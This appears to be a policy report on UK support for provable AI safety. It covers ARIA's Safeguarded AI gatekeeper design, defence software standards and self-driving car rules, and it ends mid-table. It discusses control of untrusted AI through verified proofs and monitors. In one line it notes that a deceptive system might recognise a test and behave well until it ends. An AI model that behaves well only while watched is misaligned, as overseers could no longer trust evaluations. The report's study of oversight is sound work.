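# Provable AI safety in UK government policy: regulatory groundwork or research bet

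## Provable AI safety and the ways a British rule could demand it

Provable AI safety is the attempt to show by mathematical argument, not just testing, that an AI system stays within stated limits. Some researchers call it guaranteed-safe AI. It builds on formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or chip meets a precise specification. Researchers are trying to extend this method to systems that learn their behaviour from data and act in the physical world.

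The British state has funded provable AI safety through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research and chooses its own projects. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set aside £59 million over four years. In 2024, Labour also promised to bind the few companies building the most powerful models by law. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. The money could therefore be groundwork for a rule that companies will one day have to meet, or a bet on research with no rule behind it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a guarantee is and how Britain makes a technical requirement binding.

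### The three parts of a guarantee

ARIA's programme works from a definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Under this definition, a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. It has to include every effect that matters for safety, and modellers should err on the pessimistic side where they are unsure. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in a language exact enough for a machine to process. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. That evidence may be a proof that a bad outcome never happens, or a proven upper limit on its probability.

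Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised testing is grade 1 and a standard set of tests is grade 2. The middle grades cover automated searches for failures. Strong guarantees start at 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined after a finite run. At 9, it produces a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure in the model is no higher than the bound. At 10, people can also read and check the proof.

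Finding such a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy and can be done with a few hundred lines of code. A company could therefore let an untrusted AI search for the proof and hand the result, called a proof certificate, to a regulator, who would only have to run the checker. But the regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system actually in use, as Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme plan of May 2026.

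### A worked example: keeping the grid at 50 Hz

Great Britain's electricity alternates at close to 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency drops until something makes up the difference. *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, by Dyke, director of system operations at the National Energy System Operator (NESO), gives the limits. The frequency should stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz in steady running, and should fall no lower than 49.2 Hz after a credible loss such as a generator disconnecting. At 48.8 Hz, customers could lose power.

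A neural network might decide, second by second, how much power a fleet of batteries should release. Its world model would contain equations for how fast frequency falls after a loss of a given size, how likely each generator is to fail, and how fast the batteries respond. The specification could be one line stating that the chance of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz in any year is at most 1 in 23.

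That figure comes from a real case. According to the energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), NESO calculated that another 200 MW of fast-acting backup would cut the risk of the grid's frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23. NESO's figure is an estimate, not a proved bound. If a verifier did prove it as a bound for the imaginary controller, the yearly chance of a breach within the model would be at most 1/23, or about 4.3%.

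Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple bound for cases where the model is occasionally wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, behaviour proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per day for a year (n = 365) and ε at 1 in 10,000, the result is about 0.964, which leaves a 3.6% chance that the model fails at some point in the year. In the worst case, every such failure ends in a breach, and the total risk is 4.3% plus 3.6%, or 7.9%, which is roughly one breach in 13 years. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the total is about 35%, or one in three years. The proof is identical in both cases, so it can't show which ε is right.

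The grid has already failed in this way, though under an engineering rule rather than a proof. On 9 August 2019, National Grid ESO, which then ran the system, was holding 1,000 MW of automatic backup, the amount the rules required to cover the loss of the single biggest generator (National Grid ESO, 2020). Two generators dropped out, removing 1,378 MW. Another turbine tripped just as the frequency began to recover, and a technical report by National Grid ESO put the cumulative loss at 1,691 MW. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) counted more than a million consumers with interrupted supply. A proof that the grid survives any loss up to 1,000 MW could have been correct and still not have prevented the outage, because the actual loss was larger.

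Quantifying a risk does not end arguments about the premises behind it. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, examined NESO's case at Ofgem's request and broadly agreed with its approach. But he wanted clearer evidence that the simulations reproduce real events and that the probabilities of different disturbances are what NESO claims. He also listed effects that NESO had not addressed clearly enough, including local voltage swings that could make small generators disconnect. Ofgem refused the plan in December 2025 and approved it on 28 May 2026, once NESO had supplied more support for its models. A regulator holding a proof about an AI controller would face much the same dispute, because a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. Bell also asked the industry to discuss what combination of probability and impact is acceptable, which formal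 verification cannot settle.

### What testing can and cannot show

Testers run a system on many cases and count the failures. If breaches occur at a steady rate and a controller runs for T years without one, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T a year. Showing that breaches happen less than once in 23 years therefore takes about 69 years without one. A simulator can cover 69 years quickly, but the result then depends on the simulator, which is itself a world model. Testing can also rest on wrong assumptions, and testers mostly don't write them down.

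For general-purpose AI, the bigger problem is limited test coverage. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), ARIA's original plan, observes that an evaluation uses a finite set of prompts, while users can write anything they like and chain models together in ways that no evaluator tried. Testing can therefore provide good evidence that a problem exists, but only poor evidence that none does. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

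*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) measures the gap between proof and testing for neural networks that choose operating settings for power grids. The proved worst-case violations of safety limits were larger than any found in the test cases. Some of that difference may be danger that the tests missed, but some is probably overestimation, which verification tools use to stay on the safe side. For certain networks trained without verification in mind, the bounds were so loose that checking the networks after training was impractical.

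Researchers can also prove bounds on the probability that a neural network stays safe. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing such bounds and tests it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a rocket-landing controller. Both systems have a narrow job and limits that an engineer can write down, whereas a chatbot has neither. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves ask how anyone would formalise a ban on "harmful" advice, when the harm depends on so many facts about the person and the world. A rule demanding guarantees would therefore be much easier to draft for a grid controller than for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which Labour promised to regulate.

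### How a technical requirement becomes binding

Parliament can write a requirement into an Act, but more often the Act gives ministers a power to make regulations, which contain the technical detail. For example, the Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 require grid frequency to stay within 1% of 50 Hz, as Watt-Logic (2024), an energy blog, explains. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 may offer a counterpart for AI. Rough describes a power in the Act to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, which ministers had not used by October 2026.

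Designated standards are a less strict route. A standards body writes a technical standard, and ministers designate it under product law. If a manufacturer follows the standard, its product is legally presumed to meet the law's general requirements. A manufacturer may use another method but has to show that it works. A designated standard that calls for proof could therefore bring proof into British law without any Act mentioning it.

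A regulator uses guidance to explain what it expects. A firm that departs from ordinary guidance doesn't break the law just by doing so, though it may have to explain its decision after an accident. Procurement terms bind only the supplier who signs the contract, but the department can make them as strict as it likes without legislation.

These routes combine, as in Ofgem's ruling. An industry standard sets the frequency limits, a condition in NESO's licence makes the standard binding, and Ofgem used both to direct the changes that NESO had recommended. Parliament did not vote on the 200 MW. Ofgem treated the 1-in-23 figure as part of the case for the changes and did not make it a limit. A regulator can therefore weigh a calculated guarantee as evidence without requiring anyone to produce one.

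### Who makes the decisions

Ministers set policy, introduce bills and make regulations. From February 2023 they ran AI policy through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham abolished on becoming prime minister in July 2026. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), under Jonathan Reynolds (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and online safety to the culture department (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce, chaired by the former science minister Lord Vallance, now leads overall strategy from the centre of government.

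| Period | Prime minister | Responsibility for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | DSIT, under Michelle Donelan |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | DSIT, under Peter Kyle |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | DSIT, under Liz Kendall |
| From July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Cabinet Office for AI strategy; DBIST for science and innovation |

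The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the government body that tests advanced models before and after release. It also moved to the Cabinet Office. ARIA is an arm's-length body, so ministers fund it but don't make its individual decisions. In his plan, Dalrymple described AISI's technical work as informing policy very directly, and ARIA as funding fundamental research that might open up new options in three to ten years.

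Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs who question ministers and publish reports. The government replies to the reports but does not have to follow their recommendations. The main committee for AI has been the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which examined the break-up of DSIT in September 2026 and has since become the Science and Technology Committee.

### Five levels, from absent to required

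A British document on AI can treat mathematical guarantees in one of five ways.

1. Guarantees are absent. The text deals with AI safety or regulation, and a search for proof, formal verification, guaranteed bounds and their synonyms, annexes included, finds nothing that applies to AI. An explicit refusal to ask for guarantees also belongs here, with a note that it is a refusal.
2. Guarantees are funded as research. There is a budget, a grant call or a programme, and the only people with duties are the grant-holders.
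3. Guarantees are listed as an optional technique. Officials name formal verification among the methods that a company may use, and a company that picks another method suffers nothing for it.
4. Guarantees are planned as a future standard. The government states that companies will have to supply them, or will be able to use them to show compliance, and attaches some machinery: a draft clause, a consultation, a commission to a standards body, a date. A minister's hope in a speech is too little.
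5. Guarantees are required. A text in force, or a signed contract, names who must supply the proof or the proved bound and what follows if they don't.

Some documents will be hard to assign to a level. A duty to provide "adequate evidence of safety" belongs on the third level at most, even if a proof would satisfy it, because a company could comply with test results alone. A requirement for one kind of product does not change what is required of other kinds. Reaching the second level also does not automatically lead towards the fourth. Ammann suggests that verified work might be used to get a regulator to accept a vendor's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), but this is a research director's ambition and does not bind any regulator. Funding starts to look like groundwork when a body with power over companies has committed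 to using the results.

A policy paper that omits provable guarantees is weaker evidence that the government has no plan to require them than one that rejects them outright. The drafters may have thought the matter too technical, outside their subject, or better left to later guidance. As an invented example, suppose a government that plans to require guarantees would leave them out of 60% of its general papers on AI, and a government with no such plan would leave them out of 95%. After one such omission, a reader who started at even odds should be about 61% confident that there is no plan. Suppose also that the first government would publish an outright refusal 1% of the time and the second 20%. One refusal would take the same reader from even odds to about 95%. Five omissions would bring the odds to roughly ten to one if they were independent, but officials copy wording from one paper to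 the next, so the combined evidence is weaker than that. An omission matters most where a mention would have been natural and easy, as in a catalogue of assurance methods, and least in a short strategy about economic growth.

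## Proof and its alternatives in British rules for defence software and self-driving cars

In April 1991 the Ministry of Defence (MoD) required proof for safety-critical software when it issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which made formal methods compulsory. Formal methods, which include formal verification, are techniques for describing a program in mathematical notation and reasoning about it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety test for vehicles that learn much of their driving from data. The test compares them with good human drivers, and a manufacturer can pass it without a mathematical proof.

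### What suppliers had to produce in 1991

In April 1989 the defence minister Tim Sainsbury told an MP that the MoD would decide how far to make formal methods mandatory through consultation (Hansard, 1989). The draft came out later that year and caused a row. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, a history of the two related standards, describes 00-55 as an important forum for the hopes and fears of British safety engineers. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that some suppliers thought the level of formality unrealistic with the technology of the time. The MoD kept the requirement anyway, and *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55* (Bradley, 1993) described the interim standard as mandating formal methods across a large and influential industry.

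The early drafts required a supplier to write a formal specification, stating in mathematical notation what the software should do, and then a formal design. The supplier also had to provide formal arguments that the design met the specification and that the code followed the design. These arguments did not replace testing. The guidance volume, the Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/1(1991)*, has separate chapters on formal arguments and on dynamic testing, which means running the program. Other chapters cover an independent safety auditor and a log of safety records.

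The standard covered the specification and the verification but had no mathematical world model. A companion standard, 00-56, covered hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what could go wrong around the software and how critical each program is. A supplier could therefore prove that the code met its specification, but engineers still had to judge whether the specification would keep anyone safe.

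Defence standards bind suppliers through contracts. The preface to the Ministry of Defence's *DEF STAN 00-56 (PART 1)/4*, a later edition of the companion standard, limits the standard's use to the MoD and its contractors. Once a contract included the 1991 standard, formal methods became a requirement, which is the fifth level of the scale.

### VIPER and the meaning of "proved"

While the MoD was preparing the standard, its own researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Malvern had a microprocessor with a similar selling point, called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability). Its designers wanted to specify mathematically how the chip should behave and to prove that the detailed design implemented that specification. Newspapers and magazines called it mathematically perfect and failsafe (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). In April 1988 Sainsbury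 told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be used in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988).

But the proof of the VIPER processor was incomplete. The specification had several levels, from the way the processor executes an instruction down to individual logic gates, and researchers proved only that some of these levels agreed with each other. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, by Cohn, who had worked on the proof at Cambridge, uses VIPER to examine the limits of formal proof for hardware. Even a complete proof would have shown only that the descriptions of the chip agreed with each other, not that the manufactured chip matched them.

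Customers had paid for something stronger. Teknis, an Australian firm building a railway signalling and crossing system around VIPER, threatened to sue for misrepresentation, according to a news report that Windley (1990) sent to a mailing list. MacKenzie writes that a small British firm that had licensed the technology sued the Defence Secretary after computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas criticised the claim of proof. The firm ran out of money before a hearing, so no court decided what a seller promises by calling a design "proved". In May 1991, seven weeks after the MoD issued its interim standard, the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the department would accept full responsibility for deaths caused by VIPER design errors (Hansard (1991)).

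A rule that demanded only "a proof" would invite the same dispute. To avoid that, the rule would need to state which description must match which other description, and who checks the match.

### SHOLIS: the cost of complying

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) advises a naval crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits for each type of helicopter and operation, and raises an alarm when the readings exceed them. Praxis Critical Systems, a subcontractor, wrote the software for the MoD in a project that began in 1993. King and colleagues believe this was the first project completed under the 1991 standard.

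The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and produced about 150 proofs covering some 500 pages. The main safety property was that the crew must get a warning when readings are outside the limits and must not get one when readings are inside them, because a false alarm could prevent an aircraft from landing safely.

They then wrote the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the Ada programming language. SPARK's tools convert claims about the code into small theorems called verification conditions. SHOLIS had about 9,000 of them. Of these, 3,100 concerned the program's functions and safety properties, and the other 5,900 ruled out errors such as division by zero. An automatic tool proved 6,800, and the engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive prover.

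The whole project took 19 person-years. *The Value of Verification* by King, Hammond and colleagues (1999), an earlier version of the paper, shows where the effort went and where the faults turned up. The last column of this table is the share of faults divided by the share of effort.

| Activity | Faults found | Total effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
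| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Testing of individual units | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Validation testing of the system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |

The two kinds of proof together took about 1.2 person-years, while all the testing took about seven. Proving the specification found faults ten times as efficiently as unit testing did.

That ratio is somewhat biased towards proof, because the specification proofs came first and had more faults to find. King and colleagues also give a fairer comparison. While the provers worked on the specification, another team wrote test cases from the same document, with similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the document and the test writers found four, although both the developers and the independent checking team had already reviewed it. King and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply a prover has to understand the text.

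This evidence comes from one project with 330 faults, and nobody had analysed how serious they were. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis. The figures are also old, and Ladkin (2016) points out in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects* that engineers have since become better at using formal techniques, so a similar project might now be cheaper.

Proof also missed faults in two small but critical calculations because the SPARK tools could not analyse rounding precisely; unit testing found them. The device drivers had no formal specification to prove them against. The compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, had a bug in its optimiser, so the team had to switch the optimiser off. King and colleagues credit their success partly to the simple architecture, a single program on a single processor, and doubt that they could have achieved as much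 on a heavily distributed system.

SHOLIS was also easier to verify than a neural network because engineers had written its rules, whereas nobody writes the rules inside a trained network. The engineers could therefore say what each critical procedure was supposed to do and prove that it did so.

The customer inspected none of the proofs. A separate team within Praxis reviewed a sample of the specification proofs and found only typographical errors. It also reviewed the code proofs, which anyone with the tools could rerun. A regulator that asked for proof certificates would need to check them itself or pay someone other than the supplier to do it.

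### From compulsory proof to safety cases

The MoD had replaced the interim standard by the time the SHOLIS results appeared. The second issue, *Def Stan 00-55* (1997), took effect on 1 August and covered "safety related" software, a wider category than "safety critical". Its contents list, published by the standards seller Intertek Inform, includes a software safety case, the selection of methods, and software of differing safety integrity levels, the grades that reflect how much depends on a program. A proof would now be one piece of evidence within the safety case.

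The larger change came with a new edition of 00-56 in December 2004, which set goals and left suppliers to choose their methods and defend them in a safety case. The MoD declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005, according to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014). Suppliers could still use proof, but they had to justify it. Galloway and Paige's *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards* offers a template for justifying the use of a proof tool in place of some tests.

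The SHOLIS figures suggest that the cost of proof alone does not explain the relaxation, at least for small programs. A shortage of skills probably contributed, since all four SHOLIS proof engineers had worked with formal methods for several years and few suppliers could have found such people. The MoD also wanted to use software that had not been written for it. By 2009 it had commissioned guidance on using commercial off-the-shelf products in safety-critical systems and on accepting civil standards in place of military ones. Finished products usually have no formal specification, and writing one afterwards, with matching proofs, could mean redoing much of the development. A strict proof rule would therefore have excluded many of them.

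Setting goals meant telling companies to show that a system was safe without telling them what would count as showing it, which left both them and the MoD without enough instructions. The MoD had expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but Jolliffe reports that several attempts to produce it fell short. Meanwhile, the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The MoD decided to reissue it for clarity and consistency, and new editions followed from December 2014. The 2021 edition, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*, covers how suppliers achieve and assure "design integrity".

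### The safety test for self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for either.

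Instead, the Transport Secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles and have particular regard to it when judging a vehicle. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act call the first aim the safety ambition.

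The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, recommended that the minister choose the safety benchmark for self-driving cars, because the people they consulted could not agree on one. The Commissions had considered a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a standard safer than the average driver.

The government gathered views on safety principles for automated vehicles between 10 June and 1 September 2025. On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft of ten principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers were aiming to have the secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's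 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

The draft sets the standard as "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that going beyond a planned United Nations regulation would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The principles describe behaviour: vehicles should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. Officials have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess automated vehicles in pilots.

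The department has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, but it expects evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers would also need type approval, the check that a vehicle design meets technical standards. Under the draft UN regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, approval would involve a safety management system, an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods, and a safety case. Together, these should show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.

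### Whether a proof could help

Some people proposed a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department decided against it. It argues that British trials are too small to give statistically significant results and that police collision data are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures are also available only after a vehicle is on the road, which is too late to inform the decision to authorise it.

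If careful and competent drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles (an invented figure), then by the rule for failure-free testing a company would need about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its vehicles were no worse. The consultation cites research covering 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, but those miles were on American roads. A British newcomer would have only a few trial vehicles, and a major software update could make its earlier miles less informative.

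A proved bound on the risk could in principle fill this gap, since it would be available before the first passenger got in. But the consultation does not discuss this possibility, and neither it nor the draft statement mentions formal verification. The draft standard would also be hard to verify a car against. A verifier would need a limit on acceptable risk to compare the bound with, and the department has declined to set one. Neither "careful and competent" nor behaving in a way that other road users understand has a mathematical definition. The proof would also need a world model that included pedestrians, cyclists, bad weather and other people's driving mistakes.

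Some parts of the problem are easier. A manufacturer could prove that its software never requests a speed above the limit it has read from the map, or that a conventional braking program has no run-time errors. It could include either result in its safety case, or omit both and rely on tests. The draft therefore belongs on the first level of the scale, where guarantees are absent but not rejected. Their absence is only a moderate indication of future policy, because the department discusses evidence at some length but has left the authorisation process for later.

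The MoD could demand proof for SHOLIS because the helicopter limits already existed as numbers in a database and because, as the buyer, it could put its terms in the contract. A public body buying the battery controller for the electricity grid would be in much the same position, though a neural network would be much harder to verify than SPARK code. With a general-purpose AI model, the government is closer to the Transport Secretary's position, because companies develop the product for a wide market and the government has to judge it against a standard that nobody has yet written as a formula.

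## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its distance from ministers

In 1991 the MoD wrote the rule on formal methods, employed formal methods researchers and bought the software. ARIA has only the research role. Parliament created it through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*. The Act lets it conduct research, develop and exploit scientific knowledge, and share the results, or pay others to do so. It has no power to make rules for companies. It can attach conditions to a grant, such as repayment or a duty to supply information, but these bind only the recipients.

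### What ministers can tell ARIA to do

Section 3 of the Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. The government accepted in its policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021) that most programmes might fail, and predicted in its explanatory notes to the Act (2022) that ARIA would fully achieve only a small fraction of its most ambitious goals. A minister who needed a working method of proof by a certain date would have had little reason to rely on ARIA.

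Ministers can give ARIA orders only on grounds of national security. The explanatory notes mention stopping an activity or a partnership, but the power in section 5 is wide enough to cover an order to start one. A minister who saw advanced AI as a security threat could therefore, in principle, order ARIA to work on it, though the order would not bind any AI company.

Ministers have some influence over ARIA through appointments. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, who must form a majority of the board, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser sits on the board automatically. The Secretary of State also chose the first chief executive. Since then the chair has picked the executives, and a minister can veto a choice only on national security grounds. Ministers can dissolve ARIA, but not before February 2032 and only if both Houses of Parliament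 agree.

ARIA's sponsoring department gives it a share of the departmental budget as grant-in-aid, which is general funding rather than payment for specified work. The department can attach conditions, which typically concern the proper management of public money. Under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the Treasury had to clear only one business case for ARIA's whole first funding settlement, so ARIA did not need its approval for each programme. The agreement also exempts ARIA's research from the rule that public bodies normally need permission for "novel" or "contentious" spending.

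Ministers can still nudge ARIA's research toward a policy aim. DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) records that in April 2023 the department added a line asking ARIA to have regard to climate and environmental goals, without prejudice to its freedoms.

In Parliament, ministers presented this distance as the point of the agency. George Freeman, then science minister, told the Commons in January 2022 that the government had structured ARIA "to avoid meddling Ministers", even those with a good idea, according to a transcript republished by Parallel Parliament. But in a 2022 exchange with Graham Stringer, he also said that ARIA's future funding would depend on whether the government was satisfied with its value. The business department confirmed in a written answer that it would not give ARIA an overarching mission. Sarah Hodgetts, a senior official there,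 told Research Professional News that ministers across the UK's governments had "signed in blood" to protect the agency's independence.

A grant from ARIA is therefore not in itself a ministerial decision about regulation. Ministers decide how much money the agency gets, ARIA chooses its programmes, and a programme director decides which projects to fund. None of them has to take a view on whether AI companies should supply proofs. ARIA can hardly have designed Safeguarded AI for Labour's promised bill either, though the programme could have become useful to it. The Next Web (2024) reported the launch on 11 April 2024, when the Conservatives were still in office and the bill was three months away.

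ARIA also lacks a customer. The government modelled it on DARPA, the American defence research agency, which works towards the US Department of Defense's objectives. In its 2021 statement, the government chose not to tie ARIA to any one department, although it hoped that several might become customers. No department is waiting for the results, so a successful proof tool would still need somebody with authority to adopt it.

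Because ARIA is independent of ministers, its papers are limited evidence of their plans. A programme document that leaves out regulators shows what ARIA intended, but officials elsewhere could have been drafting rules. ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so any private talks between its staff and a regulator would be hard to trace, although DSIT could release any records it held.

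### How the gatekeeper works

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed Safeguarded AI and directed it until 2026. His idea was to use powerful AI without having to trust it. A general-purpose model would never control a power grid directly. Engineers would use it to build a narrower system, and a "gatekeeper" would let that system act only after a proof had passed a check. In his original plan, Dalrymple described a process with roughly these steps:

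1. Experts describe the task. With help from adapted copies of a frontier model, they write the world model and the safety specification. The AI assistants propose changes, and people review every one, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple wanted to limit these assistants to roughly human ability.
2. Developers train a controller. They turn another copy of the model into a network for this one task, training it to be easy to verify as well as good at the job. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation becomes a new training example.
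3. Another AI, possibly far more capable than any person, searches for a proof.
4. A proof checker, which engineers have formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof certificate.
5. People decide whether to deploy the system. Groups with a stake in the outcome agree on acceptable risks and compare them with the proved figures.
6. A monitor watches the running system for signs that the real world has departed from the world model.

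The check in the fourth step is stricter than a test result, which gives only an average rate of unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple wanted a bound that holds for every starting condition C in an infinite family I:

P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for all C in I.

Suppose a battery controller never fails in ordinary weeks but fails half the time in severe storms, which make up 1% of weeks. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, so it passes a test with a limit of 1%. The gatekeeper would reject it because the risk under one condition, severe storms, is 50%. But if the modellers left severe storms out of I, the gatekeeper would approve it.

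Verifying a whole neural network may be too hard, so Dalrymple also considered checking its actions one at a time. Before each action, a fast verifier must confirm that a simple backup controller could still very probably bring the system back to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, relying on the verifier's confirmation at the previous step that it could recover. On the grid, the network might propose draining the batteries to smooth out a small dip in frequency. The verifier would check whether enough charge would remain to cover the loss of a large power station, and if not, the backup would hold the charge in reserve. This method would require a working backup and a fast enough verifier, but engineers would not need to understand the network.

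In Dalrymple's example of a specification, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must stay below 1 in 10,000. This doesn't cover failures to help. A blackout that would have happened with the batteries idle doesn't count against the controller, even if a better controller would have prevented it. A grid operator would need another specification to cover such failures, and somebody would have to set both limits.

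### The technical areas and the planned demonstrations

Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas, each meant to disprove a common objection. For technical area 1 (TA1), the objection was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. For TA2, it was that AI trained to meet such a specification could not compete economically, and for TA3, that nobody would use it.

| Original area | Work planned in 2024 | Scale announced | Position in late 2026 |
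|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Languages for models and specifications, a proof checker, tools for human reviewers | £3.5 million for the first call, on theory | Renamed Tooling, with a larger budget |
| TA2, Machine Learning | AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| TA3, Applications | Trials in sectors such as energy, telecoms and medicine | Two to four full teams, after a wider first phase | Renamed TA2, with cybersecurity first |

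The £18 million was almost a third of the budget. ARIA planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and then choose a winner. Dalrymple set strict terms for the winner, including tight security and a board whose sole mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceeded its risks. He set these terms because success would also make AI easier to misuse.

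For the demonstrations, he looked for problems that scientists already understood but that had many interacting parts. Each also needed an existing method to beat, potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and users who were holding back from AI because they could not rely on it. He wanted at least one working example by the end of the programme. Balancing Britain's electricity grid was an obvious candidate. ARIA put the cost at £7 billion in 2022/23, so saving even 1% would be worth £70 million a year.

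Nine teams received TA3 funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. One Oxford project, SAGEflex, deals with the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that could help balance the grid. A central controller would struggle to manage so many devices, so the researchers are studying AI agents that make local decisions and learn to cooperate. Grid operators have not adopted this kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to develop safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform.

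Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA listed clinical trials among the programme's possible applications at its launch and still did in 2026.

These projects targeted the companies and operators that might use the technology, and none needed a change in the law to succeed. But the grid work had a plausible path to a regulator, because NESO must justify its frequency rules to Ofgem and could have included a proved bound in that justification.

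### What ARIA meant by "standards"

ARIA promised "guaranteed safety standards" in the title of its launch announcement. By May 2024, its programme page described the aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI", and ARIA was still using that line in April 2025. A reader could easily take this wording as a promise of rules for companies.

The launch announcement contains no such promise and does not name a standards body, a regulator or a law. Dalrymple compared the assurances he wanted with those in nuclear power and passenger aviation, where companies must satisfy a regulator before they may operate. He applied the comparison only to the level of safety and did not propose a licensing system for AI. "Standards" here seems to mean how safe a system is, rather than a compliance standard, which a company must meet or can use to show that it has obeyed a rule.

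The original plan comes closer to discussing compliance in a passage about intellectual property. Dalrymple wanted the TA1 software to be open source because he ultimately saw it as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism". Different parties would use it to check certificates proving that each other's AI systems complied with "internationally agreed norms". He added that cryptography might let parties who distrust each other check a guarantee, though this would take a large but falling amount of computation. A company might then be able to prove a property of its model without handing the model over. But the plan does not name a body to write or enforce the norms. The only British government body it mentions is AISI, with which ARIA intended to look for ways to collaborate.

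Dalrymple expressed his theory of how the world might adopt the approach as a game between two AI developers. Each can use powerful AI freely ("mainstream") or only inside systems with quantitative guarantees ("safeguarded"). Winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. The table shows the first developer's expected payoff.

| First developer's choice | Other developer chooses safeguarded | Other developer chooses mainstream |
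|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

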